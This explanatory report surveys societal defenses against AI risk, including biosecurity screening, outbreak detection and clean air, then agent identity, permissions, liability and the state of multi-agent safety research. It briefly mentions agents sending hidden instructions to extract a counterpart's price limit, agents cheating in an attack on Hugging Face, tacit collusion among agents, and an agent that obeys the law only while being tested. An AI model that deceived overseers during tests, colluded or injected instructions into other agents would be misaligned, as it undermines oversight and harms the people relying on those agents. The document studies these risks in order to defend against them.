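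Screening software can work well when companies keep it up to date. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that existing software often failed to recognize them. They worked with the software's developers on an update, and the updated tools caught an average of 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to still work. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. AI helps defenders by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does, whereas older software mostly checks whether the sequence resembles one on a list.

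Much depends on whether companies screen orders at all, and how carefully. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen their orders, and the group estimates that they account for about 80 percent of the market. But in a 2024 exercise by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that good screening should have stopped. As with misuse safeguards on AI models, a determined customer can look for the least careful supplier.

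A legal requirement would reduce this problem. In 2024 the White House published rules under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, but it ordered a revision in May 2025. Such rules affect careless suppliers only if they want to sell to researchers with federal grants. The rules also need to cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

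### Detecting outbreaks by sequencing

Doctors may take weeks to notice a new disease if its first symptoms look like flu. Sequencing the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travelers can reveal it sooner. Detection lets every other response start earlier, though it doesn't stop infections by itself.

A US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention program tested nasal swabs from volunteers among passengers arriving at four airports. It detected one variant of the Covid virus 7 days before anyone else in the US reported it, and another 43 days before (Wegrzyn, Appiah and colleagues, *Early Detection of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Variants Using Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance*, 2022). The program was looking for a known virus, but finding an unknown one requires metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, most of it from harmless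 bacteria.

Suppose that when one person in 1,000 is infected, one fragment in 100 million in a city's sewage comes from the new virus. Reading 100 million fragments would turn up one on average, and would miss the virus completely 37 percent of the time. Reading a billion would turn up ten, which is much harder to miss. Alternatively, the larger number of fragments could reveal the virus when a tenth as many people were infected. If infections double every four days, that is

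4 × log₂(10) ≈ 13 days earlier.

Each further gain of 13 days costs another tenfold increase in sequencing, so cheaper sequencing would help more than almost anything else.

AI helps mainly by sorting genetic fragments from wastewater. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code from wastewater. The model recognized human pathogens better than earlier models did. Similar software could flag a suspicious fragment that matches nothing in the databases. But health officials would still have to decide how to respond to an alarm when there are no sick patients to confirm it, and a few false alarms could make them slow to act on a real one.

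### Cleaning the air

Buildings can reduce airborne infections, whether from known or unknown germs, by bringing in more outdoor air, filtering indoor air, or using ultraviolet light to inactivate germs. These measures don't stop diseases that spread by touch, food or insects, and they help less when people are face to face.

The level of airborne germs in a well-mixed room is inversely proportional to how fast they are removed. If ventilation, filters and natural decay together have the same effect as supplying two roomfuls of clean air an hour, raising that to six cuts the level by two thirds. Going from six to ten cuts the remainder by only 40 percent, so the first improvements reduce the level most.

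Some of the best evidence that ultraviolet light can prevent airborne infection comes from a hospital in Lima. In *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission* (2009), Escombe, Moore and colleagues piped air from a ward into enclosures of guinea pigs. Of the animals that breathed untreated air, 35 percent caught tuberculosis, compared with 9.5 percent when ultraviolet lamps were running near the ward's ceiling. Newer lamps use a shorter wavelength called far-UVC, which appears safer for people in the room. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) tested these lamps in a room-sized chamber, where they reduced live airborne bacteria by 98 percent.

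There is much less evidence about how many infections these measures prevent in schools and offices, because the people who use those buildings also catch diseases on the bus and at home. AI adds less here than in the other biological defenses. It could adjust fans to the number of people in a building or help designers place the lamps, but people still have to buy and install the equipment.

### Faster vaccines and treatments

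Countermeasures such as vaccines, drugs and antibodies reduce the harm from an outbreak that the other defenses failed to prevent. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Covid vaccines saved about 14 million lives in their first year. They would have saved more if they had come sooner. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, compared with the 326 days it took for the first authorized Covid vaccine with full trial results.

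Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna had finished designing its vaccine about two days later. An AI system that designed the same vaccine instantly would have shortened development by less than 1 percent. Most of the development time went on trials and on preparing to manufacture the vaccine, and delivering it to most of the world took far longer.

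AI can help more where design is hard. In *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues had AI agents design 92 small antibody-like proteins against recent forms of the Covid virus. Laboratory tests identified two promising starting points for a treatment, but neither had gone through trials in people. AI might also shorten later steps by choosing trial sites where an outbreak is growing or predicting which factory processes will fail.

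A better way to save time is to do the slow work in advance. Researchers can develop and test vaccines against each family of viruses before an outbreak, and governments can pay factories to stay ready. AI could help people prepare for many more virus families than they could handle alone. Responding to a new virus would then require only small changes to a vaccine that had already been through most of its trials.

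### Copying a fix and maintaining a filter

If a patch takes $50,000 of work and protects a billion devices, it costs a two-hundredth of a cent per device. The cost of cleaning air, by contrast, grows with the number of rooms. Suppose an air cleaner costs $300 and needs $100 of filters and electricity a year. Equipping a million classrooms would cost $300 million, then $100 million a year after that. A school that stopped changing its filters would gradually lose its protection.

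A software patch removes only one known flaw, but a clean-air system bought this year will, if maintained, work about as well against a disease that appears in ten years. The closest software equivalent is a verified kernel, which rules out whole classes of flaw before anyone has found an example.

AI also helps less where the slow steps are physical. It can write and test patches and help overworked maintainers review them, so several of the delays that hold back Glasswing could shrink as models improve. But it can't speed up a trial participant's immune response or install air filters in classrooms. Six months' warning might be enough to repair the most important software, but it is far too short to refit a country's buildings or build vaccine factories, so that work has to be done before anyone knows which disease it will be needed for.

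## Identifying agents and holding someone responsible

Many losses in a world of AI agents will have ordinary causes, such as an order that nobody meant to place, rather than the attacks that patches, vaccines and filtered air protect against. Whoever bears the loss will want to know whose agent placed the order and who will pay.

Aligning individual systems doesn't identify agents or make anyone responsible for what they do. An aligned agent does what its principal wants, and the principal may want to take a seller's goods and disappear. Even an honest principal's agent can make mistakes, and it has no money of its own to pay for them. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, whose identities are transient. Strangers also can't easily tell whether an agent is aligned, because a dishonest agent can make the same promises.

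Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, look for assurance in what they call agent infrastructure, the technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape how it interacts with the world. This infrastructure is like traffic lights and speed cameras in road safety, while alignment is more like driver training. It can have three functions: attribution, which links actions and other facts to an agent or the people behind it; interaction, which shapes agents' dealings with others; and response, which detects and repairs harm.

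In an example adapted from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. During the negotiation, a manager realizes that she meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's system. The purchasing agent, which checked the limit only at the start, agrees to pay $18,000. The seller then spends $3,000 customizing the servers before anyone notices that the price exceeds the new limit.

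### Whose agent is it?

Before negotiating, the seller needs to know that a real company stands behind the buyer's agent. Identity binding means verifying a legal identity, such as a person's or a corporation's, and linking it to an agent or its actions. It can work like a license plate, which lets the police find the owner's name without showing it to everyone.

Banks already verify their customers' identities, and an agent that logs in to an online service can be traced to the account holder. But many services identify users only by a pseudonym, and Chan and colleagues note that agents dealing directly with each other have no comparable system. Labels on an agent's messages aren't enough, because people can remove them. A trusted intermediary could instead hold the name of the agent's owner and release it for a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

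An agent ID would identify one instance, meaning a running copy of an agent with its own memory, tools and user. An IP address can't do this reliably because it may change and several users may share it. A login to one service can't link a bad order placed there to one the same agent placed elsewhere.

### Permission to spend

The seller also needs to know what the agent may agree to. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by two engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. A service then can't tell the agent from the person.

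OAuth, a widely used standard, offers a better way. It lets someone give software limited access to an account by issuing a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. One extension requires whoever presents the token to prove that they also hold a secret key. Another can limit the token to, say, a single purchase of up to $10,000.

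None of this helps if the limit changes and the agent keeps using an old token. If the token lasts five days, the agent could keep using the old $20,000 limit for up to five days. With a token that expires after an hour, the agent would have to fetch a new one, with the new limit, within the hour. The seller's system could also check the limit with the buyer's system before closing the deal, but only if the two are compatible.

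The manager could approve purchases herself if requests are rare. NIST warns of consent fatigue, where people who get too many requests click "allow" without thinking. An oversight layer would pass only risky or unusual actions, such as orders above $5,000, to her. It would also record her decision, which could matter in a dispute.

### What a certificate can prove

The seller could learn more about the agent from a certificate, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its large orders. Browsers already use certificates to check a narrow technical fact, that a website controls its domain name, but researchers may be unable to give any meaningful guarantee of how an agent will behave in general. It is easier to certify that the buyer's bank will refuse payments above $10,000, because this doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

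Some certificates are worthless. TRUSTe, for example, certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking, according to Chan and colleagues. A 2009 study found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than other sites, presumably because untrustworthy companies had the most to gain from a seal of approval. Even a certificate that was accurate when issued may be out of date if the owner has since modified the agent.

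Attackers can also forge certificates. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Browsers accepted certificates from many issuers, so one poorly protected issuer put every website's users at risk. Similarly, one poorly protected model can undermine other developers' misuse safeguards. Major browsers now require issuers to record certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can spot a false one. Similar logs could record agents' certificates, though a public list of a company's agents might reveal a lot about its business.

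### A safe channel and a shared record

The encryption that protects online shopping keeps outsiders from reading or changing the two agents' messages. It doesn't stop one agent from sending the other something harmful, such as hidden instructions to reveal the highest price it would pay.

Chan and colleagues propose agent channels that would separate agents' traffic from people's. If malicious instructions began spreading between agents, an online seller could close its agent channel and keep serving human customers. Websites now have to use visitors' behavior or unreliable puzzles to guess which ones are agents. Agents will probably use a separate channel only if it works better for them, and that advantage may shrink as they improve at using ordinary websites.

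When the dispute begins, both companies check their logs. The buyer's log shows when the manager lowered the limit, and the seller's shows when the deal closed. Reid and colleagues describe a "broken attribution chain" when nobody can join such records. Joining them requires shared identifiers and a log that reveals tampering. One way to build such a log is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its fingerprint. Each company can also sign its own entries, which shows that it vouched for them but not that they are true.

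### Reporting and undoing the mistake

A single report of the server order would look like one company's mistake. If thirty companies reported that the same purchasing software failed to recheck spending limits, the supplier could fix it for every customer.

Some AI companies pay people to report flaws, and several nonprofits collect reports of AI incidents. But Chan and colleagues found in 2025 that no such system committed governments or the industry to respond, and that none took reports from agents. Agents could provide information about other agents that run on private computers, where no company monitors them. However, agents could also flood a reporting system with convincing false reports.

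Banks can already reverse fraudulent payments, and US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. But reversing the server payment wouldn't recover the seller's $3,000 of work. Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period during which the principals can still intervene. If the seller had waited two days to start work, the mistake might have cost almost nothing, but the same wait would delay every correct order by two days.

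Owners can become careless about supervising their agents when actions are easy to reverse, since someone else bears the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversals like insurance, with a premium or a deductible. Sellers would still find it harder to predict demand if many buyers canceled.

### Copies, forks and subagents

A license plate can identify a car partly because the car can't duplicate itself. But if someone copies an AI agent along with its secret key, both copies can sign orders as the same agent. Each copy therefore needs its own key and ID, and a record of which agent it came from.

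When an agent forks, the copies start with the same memory and then diverge. A certificate based on tests of the original becomes less reliable for each copy as its memory and tools change. Merging is even more confusing. Suppose two companies combine their agents' memories in a new agent, which makes a bad purchase because of something only one company had recorded. A simple rule would hold whoever runs the merged agent responsible to outsiders and let the companies divide the cost by contract.

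Agents can also hand work to subagents, which may create subagents of their own. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each one only part of its parent's authority. This isn't enough for spending limits. An agent that may spend $10,000 could create five subagents with limits of $9,000 each, and together they could spend $45,000 without any breaking its own limit. They all need to draw on one shared budget.

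An OAuth extension can list every agent in a chain of delegation, but under its rules a service considers only the original user and the latest agent when granting access. It treats the agents in between as background information. The list is therefore more useful for investigating a loss than for preventing one.

A company may also think it has shut down agents that are still running. Their actions would trace back to the company, though nobody there was supervising them. Revoking an agent's credentials should disable its subagents too, but without a central authority there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check those credentials. Credentials that expire quickly help, but they work poorly for long-running agents.

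### Privacy and control of the registry

A system that can trace every agent can also be used to monitor what people do with their agents. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and they don't think identity binding suits every use of agents. Cryptography can reduce the problem by letting an agent prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who that person is. Identification requirements could also depend on the stakes. An agent that looks up train times doesn't need an ID, but one that orders $18,000 worth of servers probably does.

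Whoever issues the IDs could exclude people from the market by refusing or revoking them. A dominant AI company could also refuse to recognize the IDs of its rivals' agents. Having several issuers that accept one another's IDs would spread this power, but then a single careless issuer could cause the same trouble as DigiNotar did. A right to appeal refusals would help under either arrangement.

Websites once had a similar need, and the nonprofit Let's Encrypt met it by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for agents. Commercial platforms can identify the agents they run, but they have little reason to identify agents that people run on their own machines.

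A bad design could be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. For example, the system that routes traffic between internet networks doesn't verify the routes that networks announce. Because of this, an internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan in 2008 accidentally took it down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes.

### What exists in late 2026

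Many general tools for identity and permission are finished standards, but most work on agents specifically is still drafts and advice. In January 2026, NIST's CAISI published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked the public how to secure agents. The next month it launched an initiative to promote industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

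Also in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft put off dealing with outside agents from untrusted sources until later. A company could therefore follow the resulting advice fully and still have the seller's problem of not knowing whether to trust a stranger's agent.

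In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) proposed ten principles for both business and consumer agents (summarized in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. It should also leave records that it can't alter. Current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten principles, and NIST hasn't yet produced its practical guide.

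The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common standard for signing in to websites, described a similar gap in its reply to NIST. It said that agents and their users expect detailed answers about permissions from identity systems that are still maturing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents a delegation framework that would let others authenticate an agent, check its authority and audit its actions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on ways to pass identity and permission information along a chain of services.

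| Work | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and the extensions above | Limited permission to use an account | Published standards |
| NIST (2026) on access tokens | Advice on preventing theft and misuse | Final guidelines, September 2026 |
| OAuth 2.1 | An updated version of OAuth | Draft as of February 2026 |
| IETF work on chains of services | Identity and permission that pass from one service to the next | Still emerging in August 2026 |
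| Sign-in credentials for consumer agents | A link between an agent and its user | Early work at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group |
| Ten principles for agent identity | Goals for designers | Published advice, not a standard |
| NIST guide to agent identity | Tested examples for companies to copy | Planned |

Payment companies have moved faster. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. The merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, has users sign a statement of what their agent may buy. These systems can show that an agent had permission to pay, but not that it interpreted its owner's request correctly.

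Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) is voluntary government guidance for organizations on limiting agents' risks in advance and keeping people accountable for them. Reid and colleagues' August report for the Australian government recommends the framework as guidance on single agents. The report covers dealings between organizations in more detail and identifies who could act on each risk, but it makes no policy recommendations.

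### Markets with boundaries

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose building safeguards into the markets where agents trade. They classify these markets by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily their effects reach the human economy. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people design something else.

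In a bounded market, agents might trade in credits that they could exchange for dollars only at a controlled gate. If the gate let through at most $100,000 a day, a thief who stole $5 million worth of credits could cash out only 2 percent on the first day. Sealing the market completely would further limit how much its failures could hurt people, but it would also make the market less useful to them, because agents couldn't buy anyone a server.

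Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving each user's agents an equal budget for bidding on scarce resources. This could slow a feedback loop in which capable agents win better deals, use the money to buy more computing power and become more capable still. It wouldn't stop the loop, because more capable agents would get more out of the same budget.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialized agents that trade services. In that case, testing each agent separately could miss it. The paper proposes markets with reliable identities, audits, reputation systems and circuit breakers. Monitors would map which agents influence which others and look for clusters whose combined abilities are dangerous.

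Reputation depends on identity, because a cheat who can easily get a new name can also get a clean record. Researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 90 agents each. Someone with 90 agents could have 89 of them recommend the other one. A reputation system should therefore count recommendations by principal rather than by agent.

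Agents can also behave well in many small deals and then cheat in a large one. If a good reputation is worth $2,000 in future profits, it won't deter an $18,000 theft, so the other party would need a deposit or some other protection. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give too much weight to praise when they summarize agents' reports about one another.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading when prices fall too fast. Agents may need such pauses more than people do, because one price cut could send thousands of similar agents to the same seller within seconds. Reid and colleagues describe automatic responses that escalate from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system.

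One recommendation is to keep the triggers for trading halts secret in markets for shared resources, so that agents can't game them. A known trigger can worsen a panic. In January 2016, China suspended a new stock market circuit breaker within its first week, after investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. But secrecy makes it harder to tell whether an operator uses its power fairly. If trouble spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped trading everywhere.

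### Who pays

Tracing the server order to the buyer doesn't determine who should pay for the seller's $3,000 of work, but existing law gives a fairly clear answer. Nearly every US state recognizes contracts that software makes without human review, and a business generally has to honor a deal if it gave the other side good reason to think its representative had authority. So the buyer would probably owe the seller, unless the seller knew about the new limit. The buyer might have a claim against its software supplier, though their contract may restrict it.

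A Canadian tribunal followed similar reasoning in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him.

Cases without a contract are harder. If an agent overloads a hospital's booking system while looking for an appointment, the hospital would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care to win a negligence claim. The user, the company offering the agent and the model's developer could all blame one another. Strict liability would make one of them pay even if it had been careful. This is easier for victims, but it may discourage useful services or burden someone who couldn't have prevented the harm.

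New European Union rules impose a form of strict liability on makers of defective products, including software, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injuries and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses like the seller's.

Liability works as a deterrent only if victims can find the responsible party and that party can pay. Suppose a $50,000 safeguard would remove a 1 percent chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. But an owner who faces strict liability and cares only about money will buy it only if

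q × 0.01 × min($10 million, owner's assets) > $50,000,

where *q* is the chance that victims can trace the agent to its owner. A rich owner will buy the safeguard if *q* is above 50 percent, so better identification can make agents safer as well as help victims. An owner with only $1 million would expect to pay at most $10,000, and so wouldn't buy it even if tracing were perfect.

Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged careful owners less. Chan and colleagues suggest that insurers could judge an agent's reliability partly by how often human overseers reject its actions. But no insurer could pay for the worst disasters, and they might leave nobody to bring or face a lawsuit.

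### Agents that obey the law

An agent that refused illegal orders could protect people even when liability would not. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to obey the law while serving their principals. They worry about AI "henchmen" that would commit crimes for their owners without the conscience or fear of prison that restrains many human accomplices. They suggest the law could give agents duties without rights. Courts would then have a standard for judging an agent's conduct, even though only people and companies could pay damages.

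This would have made little difference to the server order, which was a mistake and not a crime. It would matter far more if an owner told an agent to defraud sellers or carry out the kind of attack Herd described.

Laws can be vague, conflict across borders or require something terrible. A repressive government could pass a law requiring every agent to inform on its user. As a compromise, agents could refuse to commit clear and serious crimes and ask humans for advice about doubtful cases. Such agents might still match one another's high prices, since tacit collusion is often legal.

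Owners of open-weight models could also train them to stop obeying the law, and law-abiding agents might lose business to agents that cheat. A market could admit only agents certified as law-abiding. The certificate's reliability would depend on the test, and an agent that recognizes the test may obey the law only while being tested.

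## Where safety research effort goes

Tests of mixed groups, shared identities for agents and ways to detect collusion all require research, but for several years the leading AI companies published very little of it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. None was mainly about risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

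### The 80 papers

Delaney and colleagues first drew up eleven categories of research, based on existing agendas and conversations with experts. They then collected papers from the three companies' websites and from an online archive, where they searched titles for safety-related words and kept papers whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. Each paper went into the one category that fit it best. (An error in their code had left some papers out of the first version. These figures come from the corrected one.)

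| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Explain what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable in unusual situations and under attack | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
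| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Get models to report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build AI in new ways that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Create small examples of bad behavior to study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
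| Control | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is too low. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and its researchers had built Melting Pot. The search missed this work because, for example, the first author worked elsewhere or the title contained none of the search words. Still, adding five missed papers would raise the share only to 6 percent (5 of 85), about half the share of safety evaluations. A more thorough search would presumably have found more papers in other categories too.

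The count is harder to interpret because it omits unpublished work. A company may not publish research because it would help competitors, show attackers how to get around a safeguard, or take too much effort to write up. Companies probably withhold more work on robustness than on interpretability, which is fairly harmless to publish. Delaney and colleagues also left out research on protecting society from AI, such as using AI to improve cybersecurity, so their figures don't show how much defensive work the companies did.

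### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Because some research stays private, Delaney and colleagues also examined how each kind of research could benefit a company through its reputation with customers and recruits, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. They left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff, which might lead to more safety research than these incentives alone.

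| | Human feedback | Interpretability | Multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Chatbots give fewer offensive answers | It impresses technical recruits more than customers | Weak, because it may be unclear whose system caused a failure |
| Regulation | Chatbots produce less prohibited content | It could help companies meet rules that require explanations | Weak, because unclear responsibility makes rules hard to write |
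| Usefulness | Models become much more helpful | It may show how to build better models | Strong once many agents have to work together |

Multi-agent safety is also difficult because developers may need to test their systems together. Joint testing could expose trade secrets or raise antitrust concerns, although competitors can often cooperate legally on standards.

Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies built more agents, but they didn't expect the incentives to shift strongly in its favor. They named it, along with model organisms and safety by design, as an area that might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

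### Later counts

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. It credited each institution by its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

The study found that company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise when people use the models, such as persuasion, medical and financial advice, or liability for errors. Both figures are rough because they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts.

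Strauss and colleagues found that the stage after release was neglected, and this is when agents with different owners mostly meet, though the study didn't measure multi-agent research itself. Outside researchers can't easily fill this gap because the companies hold the records of how their models behave in use. Even a company may see only part of how its models are used. Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy, covered conversations in the consumer app but not traffic from businesses that build their own products on the model.

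In 2025, perhaps 20 to 25 people in technical AI safety, including at universities and nonprofits, worked full time on theory and tools for making several AI systems safe when they operate together. Roughly 150 to 300 worked on two popular branches of interpretability.

### What the developers do now

By 2026, the count of zero was badly out of date. Anthropic has published experiments on groups of Claude agents, and OpenAI has published a report on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Google DeepMind researchers have written about markets for agents, general intelligence that emerges from a network, and traps that hostile parties can set for agents. But most safety evaluations still analyze models in isolation, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

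The subject has also entered international research agendas. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It makes societal resilience one of four main areas of research because efforts to prevent harm have proved insufficient. A companion report lists multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but describes practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than those for some of the other principles.

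The developers' new work fits the 2024 analysis of incentives fairly well. Companies now sell teams of agents, so they have a commercial reason to find out why a team fails. They can also expect to be blamed when all the agents are their own, as OpenAI's were in the Hugging Face attack. Both reasons are weaker for dealings between agents with unrelated owners, and research on such dealings has grown less. Most of Anthropic's experiments used copies of one Claude model, and the group tests in its system card for Opus 4.8 mainly measured how well a team served one principal.

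### Critch's forecasts

In 2020 Critch scored ten areas of AI research on how helpful they were to existential safety and how neglected, each on a scale out of 10. He gave neglect scores for 2015 and 2020 and a forecast for 2030, and called all the scores entirely subjective. In the table, a higher neglect score means an area gets less attention than he thought it should. "Zero" in the second column means the research doesn't need to involve any particular human.

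| Area | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new situations | zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
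| Human–robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Several of Critch's forecasts look accurate so far. Preference learning, which includes training on human feedback, became the three companies' most published safety topic. Interpretability came second. Critch had expected companies to take an interest in it because it could speed up their development. Accountability has improved slowly, as he predicted, and most work on agents' identities still consists of drafts and advice.

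Agent foundations may be doing worse than he forecast. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from one small organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2024 the institute had moved away from this work because it doubted that significant results would come in time.

A surge of papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together by trial and error, might not make a world where AI systems have many owners any safer. Critch expected the area to stop being neglected altogether, but he rated it only 2 for helpfulness because he thought companies would mostly use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He saw more value in research on getting separately trained competitors to cooperate, though he worried that even this could help machines cooperate to the exclusion of people.

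Critch also argued that alignment research could do some harm, because progress in alignment lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties on their use. Training on human feedback supports his point, since it began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more useful. But the argument is weaker if companies would have released similarly powerful systems anyway, with worse alignment.

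### Making future rules feasible

Critch thought the most important thing computer scientists could do for existential safety was to prepare for what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressures for AI to have or avoid some effect on society as a whole. These differ from customers' demands. For example, a customer wants an agent that gets a good price, while the public may want agents that don't form cartels.

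Lawmakers rarely require something that looks impossible. Delaney and colleagues cite draft Chinese rules from 2023 that required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate". The final rules dropped the requirement, probably because no existing system could meet it. Early research makes a demand harder to dismiss, and so does the first company to comply. Critch added that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because the argument depends on people being able to trust them.

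If a government wanted developers to test each new model alongside their competitors' models, a company could reasonably object today that no standard test exists. If researchers had already published standard groups of models for these tests and shown that the results predicted behavior after release, the company could object only to the cost.

Rules sometimes come before the techniques needed to comply with them. The European Union's AI Act required evaluations of general-purpose models before standards bodies had worked out what those evaluations should involve. This creates demand for research, but it also gives companies a reason to develop the tests themselves and make them easy to pass. Independent research done in advance would give regulators an alternative to the companies' tests.

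Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives to use them. Critch's argument is therefore more persuasive for problems that lack a workable method, such as tracing a failure through agents that belong to different owners, than for known security practices that a company has neglected.

### The case for studying one system first

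Safety research focuses on single systems partly because of commercial incentives, but also because some researchers have expected one AI system to become decisive, as in the Sovereign Singleton and Pivotal Tool stories. If they are right, that system's alignment matters far more than its ability to bargain with rivals.

A single model is also easier to study. A researcher can give it the same task a thousand times, change one thing and run the task again. A population's behavior depends on all the agents in it, their tools and memories, and the rules they work under, so it is harder to reproduce. The June 2026 funding call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners describes the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the first major bottleneck.

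Many alignment researchers, including Critch, also see work on single systems as a first step toward solving the larger problem. The best argument for starting there is that almost everything else depends on aligning individual systems. A contract between two companies' agents is of little use if either agent might ignore its own company's instructions. If aligned AI lets people match whatever strategies unaligned systems use, as Christiano argued, they may also keep enough influence to deal with the remaining problems. Better individual agents can prevent some group failures directly, since much of the willingness to cheat in the Hugging Face attack seems to have come from each agent's own training. Interpretability, a single/single area, shares Critch's highest score for helpfulness, partly because institutions that can understand one another's AI should find it easier to cooperate. Experiments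 on groups can also go out of date quickly, as the early tests with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

But this order may leave no time for the later problems. If Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is right, the problems of a world with many owners will arrive almost as soon as alignment succeeds. Critch thought it would be a terrible idea to leave questions about collective decisions to future AI, because people who hadn't studied those questions couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable. People are also already making some choices, such as which protocols agents will use.

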